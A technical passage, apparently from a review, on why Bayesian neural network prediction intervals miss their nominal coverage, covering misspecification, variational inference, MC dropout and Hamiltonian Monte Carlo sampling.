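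Masegosa (2019) proves in *Learning under Model Misspecification* that this limit gives the best predictions only when no average of several models would predict better than the best single one. This condition always holds when the model is correct, but it may fail when the model is misspecified.

Suppose a model assumes that observations are normal with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1, but the true standard deviation is 2. With a flat prior, the 95% prediction interval covers 67% of new observations, whether the model is fitted to ten observations or a million. More data make the estimate of θ more precise, but they cannot correct the standard deviation, because the model fixes it at 1.

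Coverage can also fall as the training set grows. Suppose the noise standard deviation is 0.1, and the best function the model can represent is off by 0.3 at some input. With a small training set, model uncertainty might also be 0.3, and if that matches the real sampling error, the 95% interval covers 84% of observations. With unlimited data, model uncertainty disappears and coverage falls to 15%. *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (2024) covers this situation, where parameter uncertainty in the standard posterior vanishes but the misspecification error remains. A model that also learns its noise level would treat some of the misfit as noise and widen its intervals, but if that level is constant across inputs, the intervals would widen everywhere.

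### Posteriors built for prediction

If the collapse comes from scoring each weight setting separately, one remedy is to score their combined prediction instead. McLatchie and colleagues' predictively oriented posterior does this. With the log-likelihood as the score, it minimises

−(1/n) Σ log E_Q[ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) ] + λ KL(Q ‖ prior)

where λ sets the strength of the prior and shrinks as data accumulate. The only change to the first term is that the average is now inside the logarithm, but a spread of weight settings can now beat the best single setting, and the posterior keeps that spread however much data arrive.

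In the example with too little noise, the predictively oriented posterior settles on a normal distribution for θ with a standard deviation of √3. Adding the model's own noise gives the correct total variance of 3 + 1 = 4, so the 95% interval has 95% coverage. However, the spread in θ now makes up for the missing noise and no longer represents uncertainty about the mean.

McLatchie and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the nominal level whenever some average of the model's distributions equals the true one. If no such average exists, some error remains, and the intervals will generally not be calibrated. On the redshift data, the new posterior had much better coverage than the Bayesian one. If the original model is correct, the two approaches give nearly the same predictions in large samples, so using the new posterior does little harm.

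The evidence on neural networks is thinner and older. Masegosa derived a related method from a bound on prediction error that rewards disagreement among the sampled networks. The tests used networks with 20 hidden units on two image datasets, and the tasks included classifying the images and predicting the lower half of an image from the upper half. The new methods generally had a better test log-likelihood than standard variational inference. The exception was classification on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where no variational method beat a single trained network. Masegosa suspected that the prior was poor or the approximation to the posterior was too simple. The experiments measured log-likelihood, not interval coverage, and every variational method used an approximate posterior.

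*PACᵐ-Bayes* (Morningstar, 2020) also replaced the usual objective with one closer to predictive accuracy. In an illustration, the posterior from the new objective captured noise that varied with x, which the ordinary approximate posterior missed.

Predictively oriented posteriors have been hard to use because they have no explicit density, so standard samplers cannot draw from them. In 2025, McLatchie and colleagues described simple implementations as infeasible for high-dimensional problems. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, partly solved this by sampling m copies of the parameters jointly and scoring the average of the m predictions. This joint distribution has an explicit density, so standard samplers work, and the approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/m. But sampling m copies of a large network's weights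 is still computationally demanding, and the case studies come from epidemiology, spatial statistics and nuclear physics.

It is also unclear how much of the trouble with large BNNs comes from this collapse. Arbel and colleagues recount that even a two-layer network can fit any sample if it has more parameters than training examples, so a large network is more likely than a small one to be able to represent the true f(x). With more weights than observations, the posterior may also be far from collapsing. The noise distribution is a more likely source of the trouble, because no choice of f(x) can turn normal noise into exponential noise.

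### Priors on weights are priors on functions

A BNN's prior is a distribution over weights, but users' beliefs are usually about the function the network should learn, such as that demand rises in cold weather or that a machine's remaining life is between 0 and 200 days. The default prior of independent normal weights implies a distribution over functions that can be very different from anything the user would have chosen.

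An example network has one input and 100 hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs, and all weights and constants have standard normal priors. When the input is 1, each unit adds 1 to the output's variance, so the variance is 100 and the standard deviation is 10.

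If the user has scaled y to have a standard deviation of 1, as is common, values drawn from this prior are typically ten times too large. With 10,000 hidden units, the prior's standard deviation is 100. With two hidden layers of 100 units each, and no constants, it is 71. Widening or deepening the network therefore widens the prior, even if the user didn't mean to say that y is more variable. Reducing the variance of the output weights to 1/100 in the first network brings the standard deviation down to 1.

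A prior this wide matters little where training data are dense. Where data are sparse, it tends to make intervals too wide, whereas the usual complaint about BNNs is that their intervals are too narrow. A prior that allows too little variation does make them too narrow. A misspecified prior can therefore make coverage too high or too low, and blaming the prior for narrow intervals explains little unless someone has checked which functions it implies. An easy way to check is to draw weights from the prior before training and plot the resulting functions.

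Such a plot can reveal an absurd prior, but a prior that looks reasonable in it may still be poor. Liu and colleagues point out that users can test the likelihood against data but often have no reliable way to assess the prior outside simulations and collections of similar studies.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can reply that all of these are faults of particular models, and that a better model would fix them. If the noise is exponential, the modeler can use an exponential likelihood. If its standard deviation is unknown, the modeler can give it a prior and learn it from the data. These changes would restore the correct coverage in the two examples above, given enough data to learn the standard deviation.

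In a less obvious case, McLatchie and colleagues generated data from a linear regression in which one coefficient was +2 for about half the observations and −2 for the rest. An ordinary regression fits a single value for that coefficient, so its posterior misrepresents the data. A mixture of two regressions reproduces the data exactly, and an ordinary Bayesian analysis could use that mixture as its likelihood. But the user must then choose priors for the number of components and their weights, and the larger model is harder to interpret.

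The Bayesian neural factor copula study described earlier adds some support from neural networks. Its flexible and restrictive models both used Bayesian neural networks, but only the restrictive one fell short of 95% coverage, so Bayesian averaging itself can't have caused the shortfall.

The reply is correct, but it assumes that the user can find the fault. That is most realistic for the noise model, because plots of held-out prediction errors can reveal skewness, heavy tails or a spread that changes with x, and each of these suggests a specific change to the likelihood. Faults in the prior are hardest to find in regions without data. Deliu and Liseo observe that correct specification is rarely assured in practice, so they favour combining Bayesian models with a correction based on observed data.

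### Drawing the interval

As described at the start, the correct way to get an interval is to sample weights θ from the posterior, compute f(x; θ), add a noise draw, repeat, and take percentiles of the results. If the model also learns the noise, each noise draw must use the noise parameters for the same θ and x.

Estimating the percentiles takes many draws because few values fall in the tails. With 200 independent draws, the probability below the lower bound has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points around its target of 2.5%. With 5,000 draws, this falls to 0.2 points. Running a large network 5,000 times for every input may be too slow, but drawing noise takes almost no computation, so many noise values can be drawn for each weight setting. Extra noise draws do not make up for having too few weight settings, because the spread of f(x; θ) is estimated from those few settings alone.

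The percentiles should be taken over the pooled values from all weight settings. Computing a separate interval for each weight setting and then averaging the bounds loses the model uncertainty, because differences between the networks' means cancel out. If noise and model uncertainty both have a standard deviation of 1, averaging the bounds of 95% intervals gives ±1.96, which covers 83% of observations. Pooling the draws gives the correct ±2.77.

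## Fitting the posterior with variational inference or dropout

The least computationally demanding way to handle an intractable posterior is to replace it with a distribution that is easy to sample, as variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout do. This replacement can lower the coverage of the prediction intervals even when the prior and the noise model are right.

### The variational objective

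Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions q over the weights for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = E_q[ log q(θ) − log p(θ | D) ]

The posterior's denominator, p(D), is the same for every q, so leaving it out gives a loss with the same minimum:

loss = KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[ log p(D | θ) ]

The first term grows as q moves away from the prior, and the second falls as the sampled networks fit the data better. The negative of this loss is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Apart from a factor of n, the loss is the same objective that gives the exact posterior when q can be any distribution, so the only approximation is restricting q to a simple family.

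The divergence averages over q, so weight settings that are plausible under the posterior but missing from q add nothing to it. Settings that q includes but the posterior nearly rules out add a large penalty, because log p(θ | D) is very negative there. The best simple approximation therefore tends to fit inside the posterior. For example, if the posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks, a q that matches one and ignores the other has a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69. Ignoring the second peak is harmless if it holds the same networks with their hidden units in a different order, but if it holds different functions, the interval leaves out that part of the model uncertainty.

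The opposite divergence, KL(posterior ‖ q), averages over the posterior and favours wide approximations. But computing that average requires sampling from the posterior, which variational inference is meant to avoid.

The most common family, known as the mean-field approximation, gives each weight its own independent normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With a standard normal prior, each weight adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) to the first term of the loss. This amount is zero if the weight's distribution is the same as its prior.

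### Two correlated weights

Assuming that weights are independent can greatly understate their variance. Suppose a model has two weights whose exact posterior is normal, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is the variance it would have if the other weight were known.

The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so it is the sum of the weights at x = (1, 1) and their difference at x = (1, −1). The noise has a variance of 1. If the true weights follow the exact posterior, the 95% intervals from the mean-field approximation have these properties:

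| Input | Exact variance of f(x) | Mean-field variance of f(x) | Coverage of f(x) | Coverage of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.8 | 0.38 | 46% | 71% |
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.38 | 99% | 96% |

The exact variance is small at (1, −1) because most training inputs resembled it, and large at (1, 1) because few did. The mean-field intervals are slightly too wide at familiar inputs and much too narrow at unfamiliar ones. A test set of familiar inputs would not reveal the overly narrow intervals.

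### Bayes by Backprop

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, showed how to fit a mean-field posterior with the same gradient calculations that train an ordinary network. Their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, stores two numbers for each weight, μ and ρ, and sets σ = log(1 + e^ρ) so that σ is always positive. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a standard normal number ε for every weight.
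2. Set each weight to w = μ + σε.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w), a one-sample estimate of the loss.
4. Use backpropagation to find how the estimate changes with each w, and convert the result into gradients for μ and ρ.
5. Move μ and ρ a small step downhill.

Step 2 separates the randomness from the quantities being learned, so gradients can pass through the random draw. After training, the user computes the interval from q instead of the posterior. The method doubles the number of parameters, and Blundell and colleagues found that each iteration took about twice as long as with dropout.

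Training usually processes the data in batches. With M batches, the loss for each should include only a share of the KL term, such as 1/M. If every batch includes the full term, the term counts M times in each pass through the data and the network underfits. Blundell and colleagues had good results with unequal shares, in which the first batch of each pass gets about half of the term, the second a quarter, and so on.

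They also replaced the normal prior with a mixture of two normal distributions centred on zero, one wide and one very narrow. In their digit-recognition tests, the narrow one had a standard deviation between about 0.0003 and 0.0025. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes the same algorithm with default standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.5, neither of which is small enough to hold weights close to zero. Two networks trained with Bayes by Backprop can therefore start from very different priors. Learning the prior's parameters during training made results worse, because those few parameters quickly fit the poor initial weights and then kept the network near them.

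The original work by Blundell and colleagues gives little evidence about intervals. On one artificial curve, the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles of their network's predictions widened where there were no data, while an ordinary network's range shrank. They did not measure coverage, and they mention that variational methods are known to underestimate uncertainty.

### Monte Carlo dropout

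Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting: during training, each hidden unit's output is set to zero at random with a fixed probability. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on at prediction time:

1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay, a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights.
2. For a new input, run the network T times, dropping a new random set of units each time.
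3. Take the mean of the T outputs as the prediction and their variance as the model uncertainty.
4. Add a noise variance, 1/τ.

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs for their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. The method is popular largely because it works on any network already trained with dropout.

The width of the interval depends on two settings. One is the noise level, which the Bayesian derivation ties to weight decay:

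τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

Here p is the probability of keeping a unit, N is the number of training examples, and l sets how small the weights are under the prior. With N = 1,000, p = 0.95, l = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the noise standard deviation is 0.46. Raising λ to 0.0004 doubles it to 0.92, even though the data are no noisier. Choosing λ only for accuracy and then applying the formula may therefore give almost any width. Gal and Ghahramani instead searched for the τ with the best log-likelihood on validation data, which fits the overall width to held-out observations.

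The other setting is the dropout rate. Suppose 100 units each add +0.1 or −0.1 to the output, and the network rescales the units that remain after dropout to keep the average output unchanged. The output then has a standard deviation of 0.23 at a dropout rate of 5% and 1 at a rate of 50%. Training can offset some of this difference because the weights adapt to the rate. In one of Gal and Ghahramani's experiments, networks with rates of 10% and 20% ended training with almost the same uncertainty.

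People often choose the dropout rate for reasons other than interval width. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) uses 12.5% because classification accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%. This is a sensible way to get accurate predictions, but it doesn't guarantee that a regression interval would have the right width.

Dropout's strong log-likelihoods on the ten standard datasets are also weak evidence that it estimates model uncertainty well. On the Boston housing data, Gal and Ghahramani's network scored −2.46 with dropout and −2.59 with the dropout rate set to zero. The second version had no model uncertainty, only a noise term, but it nearly matched the −2.57 of probabilistic backpropagation, a rival Bayesian method.

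### The dispute over whether dropout is Bayesian

Gal and Ghahramani argue that dropout training is variational inference. In their derivation, minimising the dropout loss approximately minimises the KL divergence between an approximating distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. A deep Gaussian process stacks several Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. The approximating distribution randomly sets whole columns of the weight matrices to zero.

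Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that dropout changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating the posterior of the model the user chose. On test problems with exact solutions, dropout's posterior gave zero probability to the true model. This is because a trained network with, for example, 100 droppable units can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ different networks, and this finite set will almost never include the exact true weights. The paper also treats the multiple peaks in dropout's predictions as an artefact of its design, whereas Gal and Ghahramani had described such peaks as expected.

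A second objection, which matters more for intervals, comes from Ian Osband and colleagues. As *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) recounts, they argue that duplicating every observation leaves dropout's predictions unchanged, because the training loss is an average over the data, which the copies do not alter. Under exact Bayesian inference, the copies would count as new evidence and reduce the uncertainty. For linear models with a fixed dropout rate and weight decay, dropout's uncertainty does not shrink as the dataset grows.

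The Bayesian derivation of dropout requires weight decay to fall as the number of training examples N grows, so keeping it fixed departs from the Bayesian method. Many users do keep it fixed, and their intervals then don't reliably reflect the amount of data. Dropout can still give useful intervals after tuning on held-out data, but much of their usefulness then comes from the tuning.

### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

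Suppose all the training data come from machines running at either low or high load. A prediction for medium load should be less certain than one for low or high load. Foong and colleagues prove that some approximate BNNs cannot represent this "in-between" uncertainty, whatever their settings.

Their theorems cover networks with a single hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose two inputs lie on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it. With a mean-field normal distribution, the variance of f(x) at any point between them that is closer to the origin than either is at most the sum of the variances at those two inputs. The same limit applies along a line that crosses one of the planes x_d = 0 at a right angle. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it can be at most 0.14 in the gap, however wide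 the gap is.

For dropout that leaves the inputs alone, the variance of f(x) is a convex function of x, so it can never be higher between two points than at the higher of the two. The output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs hᵢ(x). If the output weights wᵢ are independent, then for given hidden-layer weights

Var[f(x)] = Var(b) + Σ Var(wᵢ) hᵢ(x)²

Each hᵢ(x)² is flat at zero on one side and rises as a parabola on the other. A sum of such curves cannot have a hump in the middle. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative near the data, lowering the variance there and allowing a hump elsewhere.

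Exact Bayesian linear regression also gives a smooth variance without a hump, so the lack of a hump isn't always a mistake. Foong and colleagues therefore checked what the exact posterior of a neural network looks like. They trained networks of 50 hidden units on two clusters of points, using mean-field variational inference and dropout. They compared the results with HMC and with the Gaussian process that a BNN becomes at infinite width, which allows exact inference. HMC and the Gaussian process agreed closely, and both were much less certain between the clusters. The mean-field and dropout networks were as confident there as near the data. The fault was therefore in the approximations, not in the model or its prior.

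How much this lowers coverage depends on the noise. Suppose the noise and the exact model uncertainty in the gap both have a standard deviation of 1. If the approximate model uncertainty is 0.14 instead, the 95% prediction intervals would have 84% coverage there. A random split of the data would rarely put test points in the gap, so PICP could still be close to 95%.

These limits don't apply to networks with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that, given enough width, mean-field and dropout distributions over such networks can match any continuous mean and variance functions. But training may not find such a distribution. They compared the approximate network's standard deviation with the Gaussian process's at 300 points along a line through both clusters. The network's standard deviations were often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at the clusters,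 and adding layers didn't help.

Foong and colleagues also started a deep network from a mean-field distribution that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, then trained it with the ELBO. The uncertainty disappeared. This points to the objective as the cause, so better optimisation would not have solved the problem.

The missing uncertainty also affected the choice of training points in a real ship-propulsion dataset with 14 inputs. Each model started with five training points, and 50 more were added where its predictions were most uncertain. The Gaussian process ended with a typical error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when the added points were random. The mean-field network with one hidden layer ended at 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random points, because its selection skipped entire clusters near the middle of the data. With four hidden layers, choosing points by uncertainty was about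 as good as choosing them at random.

### The argument for depth

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue in *Liberty or Depth* that the mean-field assumption matters much less in deep networks. Multiplying a linear network's weight matrices together gives a single equivalent matrix. Its entries can be correlated even if the original weights are independent, because different entries share factors. For example, if u, v₁ and v₂ are independent, uv₁ and uv₂ are generally correlated because both contain u. Farquhar and colleagues prove that three weight matrices are enough to make every pair of entries correlated, and partly extend the result to networks with ReLU-like units.

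A mean-field network with two hidden layers can provably match essentially any posterior predictive distribution, not only its mean and variance. However, this may require enormous width and very small weight variances, which could give a poor ELBO, so variational inference might never select the right weight distribution.

Their experiments provide some evidence that good mean-field solutions exist. On a small two-class problem, they fitted normal distributions to HMC samples from networks of about 1,000 weights. Ignoring correlations lost a lot of information in shallow networks and very little in deep ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, mean-field methods were about as accurate as methods that allow correlations. But in the two comparisons that fitted both versions with the same method, calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy,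 was about twice as high without correlations (0.046 against 0.020, and 0.057 against 0.028).

Farquhar and colleagues also point out that Foong's theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, depends on where the origin lies, and weakens quickly as inputs are added. With ten inputs, the theorem would still allow the variance in the gap to be 1,024 times the average variance at the surrounding points. They add that Foong's experiments used small networks and small datasets.

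For their own demonstration, they trained networks on two clusters of 750 points. With one hidden layer, the network showed almost no extra uncertainty in the gap between them. With three, it showed a substantial amount, though less than HMC. The three-layer result came from a single run that used a "temperature" of 65 to change the balance between prior and data (the standard objective uses 1). It therefore shows that such networks exist but doesn't establish that ordinary training finds them. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) repeats the comparison and also finds less uncertainty than HMC gives.

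The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Foong and colleagues did not use tempering and studied regression with few inputs. The strongest evidence that depth helps comes from classification. Farquhar and colleagues themselves found that mean-field inference does not perform particularly well on fairly small regression tasks, which most comparisons of prediction intervals rely on.

### Wide networks that ignore the data

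Mean-field variational inference fails in a different way when the network is wide. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, the best mean-field approximation reverts to the prior as the hidden layers get wider. The resulting intervals are roughly those a user would get without training. They may be wide enough to contain most observations, but they are useless for prediction.

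The theorem requires:

- a fixed dataset, normal noise with constant variance, and independent standard normal priors on the weights, with each layer's output divided by the square root of the width M;
- an activation function (the function each hidden unit applies to its input) that cannot change arbitrarily fast and is odd, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. The function tanh qualifies, and so does the sigmoid after subtracting a constant.

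Under the prior, positive and negative weights are equally likely, so an odd network's average output is zero. To fit the data, q has to shift the means of both the hidden and output weights, and each shift increases the KL term. Coker and colleagues prove that the best q has a total KL below a limit that does not depend on the width, M. As a result, the mean prediction can move away from the prior mean by at most an amount proportional to 1/√M, so quadrupling the width halves this maximum.

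As the network gets wider, the exact posterior approaches the posterior of a Gaussian process, which fits the data. By contrast, in a test with two observations, at −1 and +1, mean-field networks with more than about 1,000 hidden units had mean predictions within roughly 0.01 of zero everywhere.

The theorem's bounds are too loose to guarantee collapse in networks of ordinary size, although experiments showed collapse at much smaller widths than the bounds require. The theorem also does not cover ReLU networks. Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset that a mean-field ReLU network about four million units wide could still fit, but a similar network reverted almost to the prior on another dataset. In all their experiments, the fit worsened as width increased, with either activation function. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, found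 the same split between activation functions, as sigmoid networks with 1,000 or more hidden units reverted to the prior and ReLU networks did not.

This result also weakens the argument for using deeper networks. The proofs that deep mean-field networks can represent the right uncertainty assume unlimited width, but at that width, maximizing the ELBO with odd activation functions gives the prior instead. The bounds suggest that deeper networks have to be wider before this collapse happens, but Coker and colleagues leave open whether this is a real effect or a weakness of the proof.

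### Ten methods compared with HMC

The theorems concern the variance of f(x), while a user cares how often the intervals contain y. In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) compared the 95% intervals of ten methods with those of a long HMC run, which they treated as the exact posterior. All the networks had one hidden layer of 50 ReLUs and standard normal priors, and every method used the true noise level. They ran each method from 20 random starts and took the intervals from the run with the best validation log-likelihood.

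The main task was to learn y = −(1 + x) sin(1.2x) plus noise with a variance of 0.04. Eighty training points lay between −6 and −2 or between 2 and 6, and two lay in the gap from −2 to 2. The 200 test points were spread evenly from −6 to 6, so about a third fell in the gap.

| Method | Typical error (RMSE) | Log-likelihood | Coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.85 | −1.40 | 86% | 1.79 |
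| Bayes by Backprop | 2.33 | −41.12 | 46% | 1.67 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 2.92 | −106.78 | 32% | 0.81 |
| Black-box α-divergence | 1.86 | −5.41 | 78% | 6.57 |
| Matrix-variate Gaussian | 1.70 | −26.69 | 64% | 1.47 |
| Multiplicative normalizing flows | 1.11 | −13.85 | 63% | 0.92 |
| Bayes by Hypernet | 1.32 | −12.55 | 65% | 1.21 |
| Dropout | 1.45 | −5.99 | 60% | 1.64 |
| Ensemble | 0.90 | −6.65 | 84% | 1.50 |
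| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 0.86 | −3.60 | 75% | 1.37 |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | 1.18 | −1.27 | 86% | 2.62 |

Bayes by Backprop covered barely half as many test points as HMC, though its intervals were nearly as wide. Its typical error was almost three times as large, so its intervals were mostly in the wrong place. Missing uncertainty in the gap cannot explain the low coverage, because it missed 54% of the test points and only about a third of those points were in the gap. It must also have missed many points where training data were plentiful. The low coverage is therefore as much evidence of a poor fit as of narrow intervals.

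Probabilistic backpropagation also treats the weights as independent but updates them by a different rule. Noise alone would require intervals 0.78 wide, and its intervals averaged 0.81, so it added almost nothing for model uncertainty. It also had the largest error.

The matrix-variate Gaussian, normalizing flows and Bayes by Hypernet all allow the weights to be correlated. Their coverage was 63% to 65%, higher than Bayes by Backprop's but far below HMC's. Yao and colleagues suggest that the true posterior did not have the kinds of correlation these methods can capture, and that the extra flexibility makes training harder. Black-box α-divergence reached 78% coverage, but its intervals were more than three times as wide as HMC's, and their width was very unstable.

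Among the methods that do not sample from the posterior, the ensemble came closest to HMC, with similar error, slightly narrower intervals and 84% coverage. It combined 500 networks, far more than the usual five. Yao and colleagues caution that an ensemble works well only if its members find different solutions. The last two rows are sampling methods that use a random batch of data at each step. Stochastic gradient HMC had the same coverage as HMC but wider intervals, while Langevin dynamics gave intervals that were too narrow.

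These results all come from one function and one small training set, and even HMC fell well short of 95% coverage. When Staber and Da Veiga repeated the training with new samples, they found that careful tuning could bring some methods to the target coverage. Variational inference had slightly higher coverage than HMC in Shahbaba and Moslemi's experiment on artificial data, so it does not always do worse.

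Coverage cannot settle which approximation is best, as Yao and colleagues' second regression task shows. The function was 0.1x³, with no training data between −1 and 1. HMC's intervals widened in the gap because the prior allowed many functions there. Probabilistic backpropagation made the same mean predictions with much narrower intervals. It was a worse approximation to the posterior and its narrow intervals were unjustified, but it had the better log-likelihood (−0.25 against −0.42) because the true function happened to be nearly flat in the gap.

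All the methods scored 100% on coverage, so it did not distinguish them either. The test values seem to have contained no noise, because typical errors were as low as 0.12 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. Intervals wide enough for noisy observations will easily contain noise-free ones. Yao and colleagues warn that coverage and log-likelihood often fail to distinguish a bad model from bad inference. A poor approximation can hide the faults of a bad prior that a more accurate approximation could expose.

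## Fitting the posterior by sampling

Sampling methods target the exact posterior instead of replacing it with a simpler distribution. A sampler moves through weight space so that, in the long run, it spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Each weight setting it records defines a network, and the interval is computed from these networks' predictions. Sampling is slow, and stopping too early can give intervals as poor as those from a crude approximation.

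### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves

HMC treats the weights θ as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is

U(θ) = −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ)

Low ground is where the posterior probability density is high. The unknown denominator p(D) would only raise the whole surface by a constant, so HMC can ignore it. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a random momentum m, with one standard normal number per weight.
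2. Let the particle slide for a fixed time, simulated in many small "leapfrog" steps. Each one changes the momentum by half a step down the slope of U, moves the weights by a full step along the momentum, and then changes the momentum by another half step.
3. Compare the total energy, U(θ) + ½‖m‖², at the start and end. Exact motion would leave it unchanged, so any difference is simulation error. If the energy rose by ΔH, accept the new weights with probability e^(−ΔH), and otherwise record the old weights again. If it fell, always accept.

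The accept-or-reject step removes the bias that finite steps would cause. Smaller steps raise the acceptance rate but take more computation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reports an average acceptance probability of 72% for an image-recognition network with a step size of 0.00001, and 22% with steps ten times as large.

The sliding time also matters, because too short a slide leaves the particle near its starting point. If the posterior for a single weight is standard normal, the particle moves in a circle through the plane of position and momentum, and after a quarter turn its position equals its original momentum. That momentum was a fresh random draw, so the new sample is independent of the old one. Izmailov and colleagues therefore recommend a sliding time of π/2 times the prior's standard deviation, arguing that the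 prior mostly sets the scale of the posterior in large networks.

Many studies use the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a version of HMC that tunes the step size automatically and ends each trajectory when it starts to turn back on itself.

### Warm-up, chains and mixing

A sampler usually starts in a region with very little posterior probability. Users discard the early iterations, called warm-up or burn-in, and many programs also tune the step size during this period. One uninterrupted run is called a chain, and it mixes well if it moves quickly among all the regions with appreciable posterior probability.

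Successive samples resemble each other, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent draws. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate an average equally well. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.9 and the correlation decays geometrically, 1,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 53.

A low effective sample size (ESS) also narrows the intervals, because a chain that has had little time to move covers only part of the posterior's spread. On average, the variance of its samples equals the posterior variance multiplied by 1 − 1/ESS. That makes it 20% too small when ESS is 5, but only 2% too small when ESS is 43, the value for the slowest weight in Shahbaba and Moslemi's HMC run. An ESS of 43 could not explain their 72% coverage by itself. Missing a region of the posterior entirely is a worse problem, and ESS can't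 be used to detect it because it is calculated only from the places the chain has been.

Running several chains from different starting points improves the chance of noticing missed regions. The usual diagnostic, R-hat, is roughly the variance of all the chains' samples pooled together, divided by the average variance within a chain. Two long chains with variance 1 and means 1 apart have an R-hat of about 1.5, or 1.22 in versions that take the square root. Common cutoffs are 1.1 and the stricter 1.01. Even an R-hat of 1 doesn't guarantee that the chains have covered the whole posterior, since they may all have missed the same region.

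### Convergence in predictions and in weights

Chains can sample different weights and still give the same predictions, because swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 50 units has 50! equivalent orderings, about 3 × 10⁶⁴, so no chain will visit them all. Two chains that sample different orderings may have a very high R-hat for individual weights even though they represent the same functions.

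A prediction interval depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, so only the outputs need to converge. Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for both the weights and the outputs. It was below 1.1 for 91% of predicted probabilities on the CIFAR-10 photographs and 98% on IMDB, a set of film reviews, but it was very large for some weights. In a small regression problem, two chains started from different points gave almost identical means and standard deviations, including in the gaps between clusters of training data.

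Predictions can converge at some inputs and not at others. Chains may give similar predictions where data are dense, because the data constrain the function there, but different predictions in a gap, where the width of the interval depends on how many different functions the chains have sampled. R-hat for f(x) is therefore most informative at the inputs where coverage is most doubtful.

### Minibatches

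Every leapfrog step needs the slope of U, which is a sum over the whole training set. Stochastic-gradient samplers estimate it from a small random batch instead. The most widely used, according to *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Its update is

θ ← θ − h ∇Ũ(θ) + √(2h) z

Here h is the step size, ∇Ũ is the estimated slope and z is a fresh standard normal number for each weight. Without the last term, this would be ordinary training, which settles near a minimum of U. The noise keeps the weights moving around that minimum.

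Stochastic gradient HMC adds momentum, along with friction γ:

m ← (1 − hγ) m − h ∇Ũ(θ) + √(2γh) z
θ ← θ + h m

Errors in the estimated slope add energy to the particle, and friction removes it. Averaging over a batch makes these errors approximately normal, and *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (2026) uses this property to control them. Neither SGLD nor stochastic gradient HMC normally includes an accept-or-reject step, because that would require the full dataset. Their samples therefore contain errors from the minibatches and from the finite step size, both of which HMC avoids.

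The size of both errors is easy to calculate for SGLD with one weight whose posterior is standard normal. If the minibatch adds noise of variance s² to the slope, the samples settle at a variance of

(2 + h s²) / (2 − h)

instead of 1. With s² = 10 and h = 0.1, the variance is 1.58, although it would be only 1.05 with exact slopes. Reducing h to 0.01 brings it down to 1.06, but the correlation between successive samples rises from 0.9 to 0.99. A thousand steps are then worth about 5 independent samples instead of 53.

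A sampler that uses little computation can therefore make intervals too wide or too narrow. Large steps spread the samples too far, and with small steps the chain may not cover enough of the posterior in the time available. Larger batches help, because quadrupling the batch size divides s² by four, but each step then takes more computation.

### The 2021 study with 512 processors

In 2021 Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on networks of a size then used in practice. They wanted to learn what the posterior looks like, however much computation that took, and did not propose HMC as a practical method. For CIFAR-10 they used a 20-layer convolutional network, 40,960 training images and 512 of Google's TPU processors. Each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps, or about an hour. They ran three chains, each with 50 warm-up iterations followed by 240 samples, which required as much computation as 60 million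 ordinary passes through the training data.

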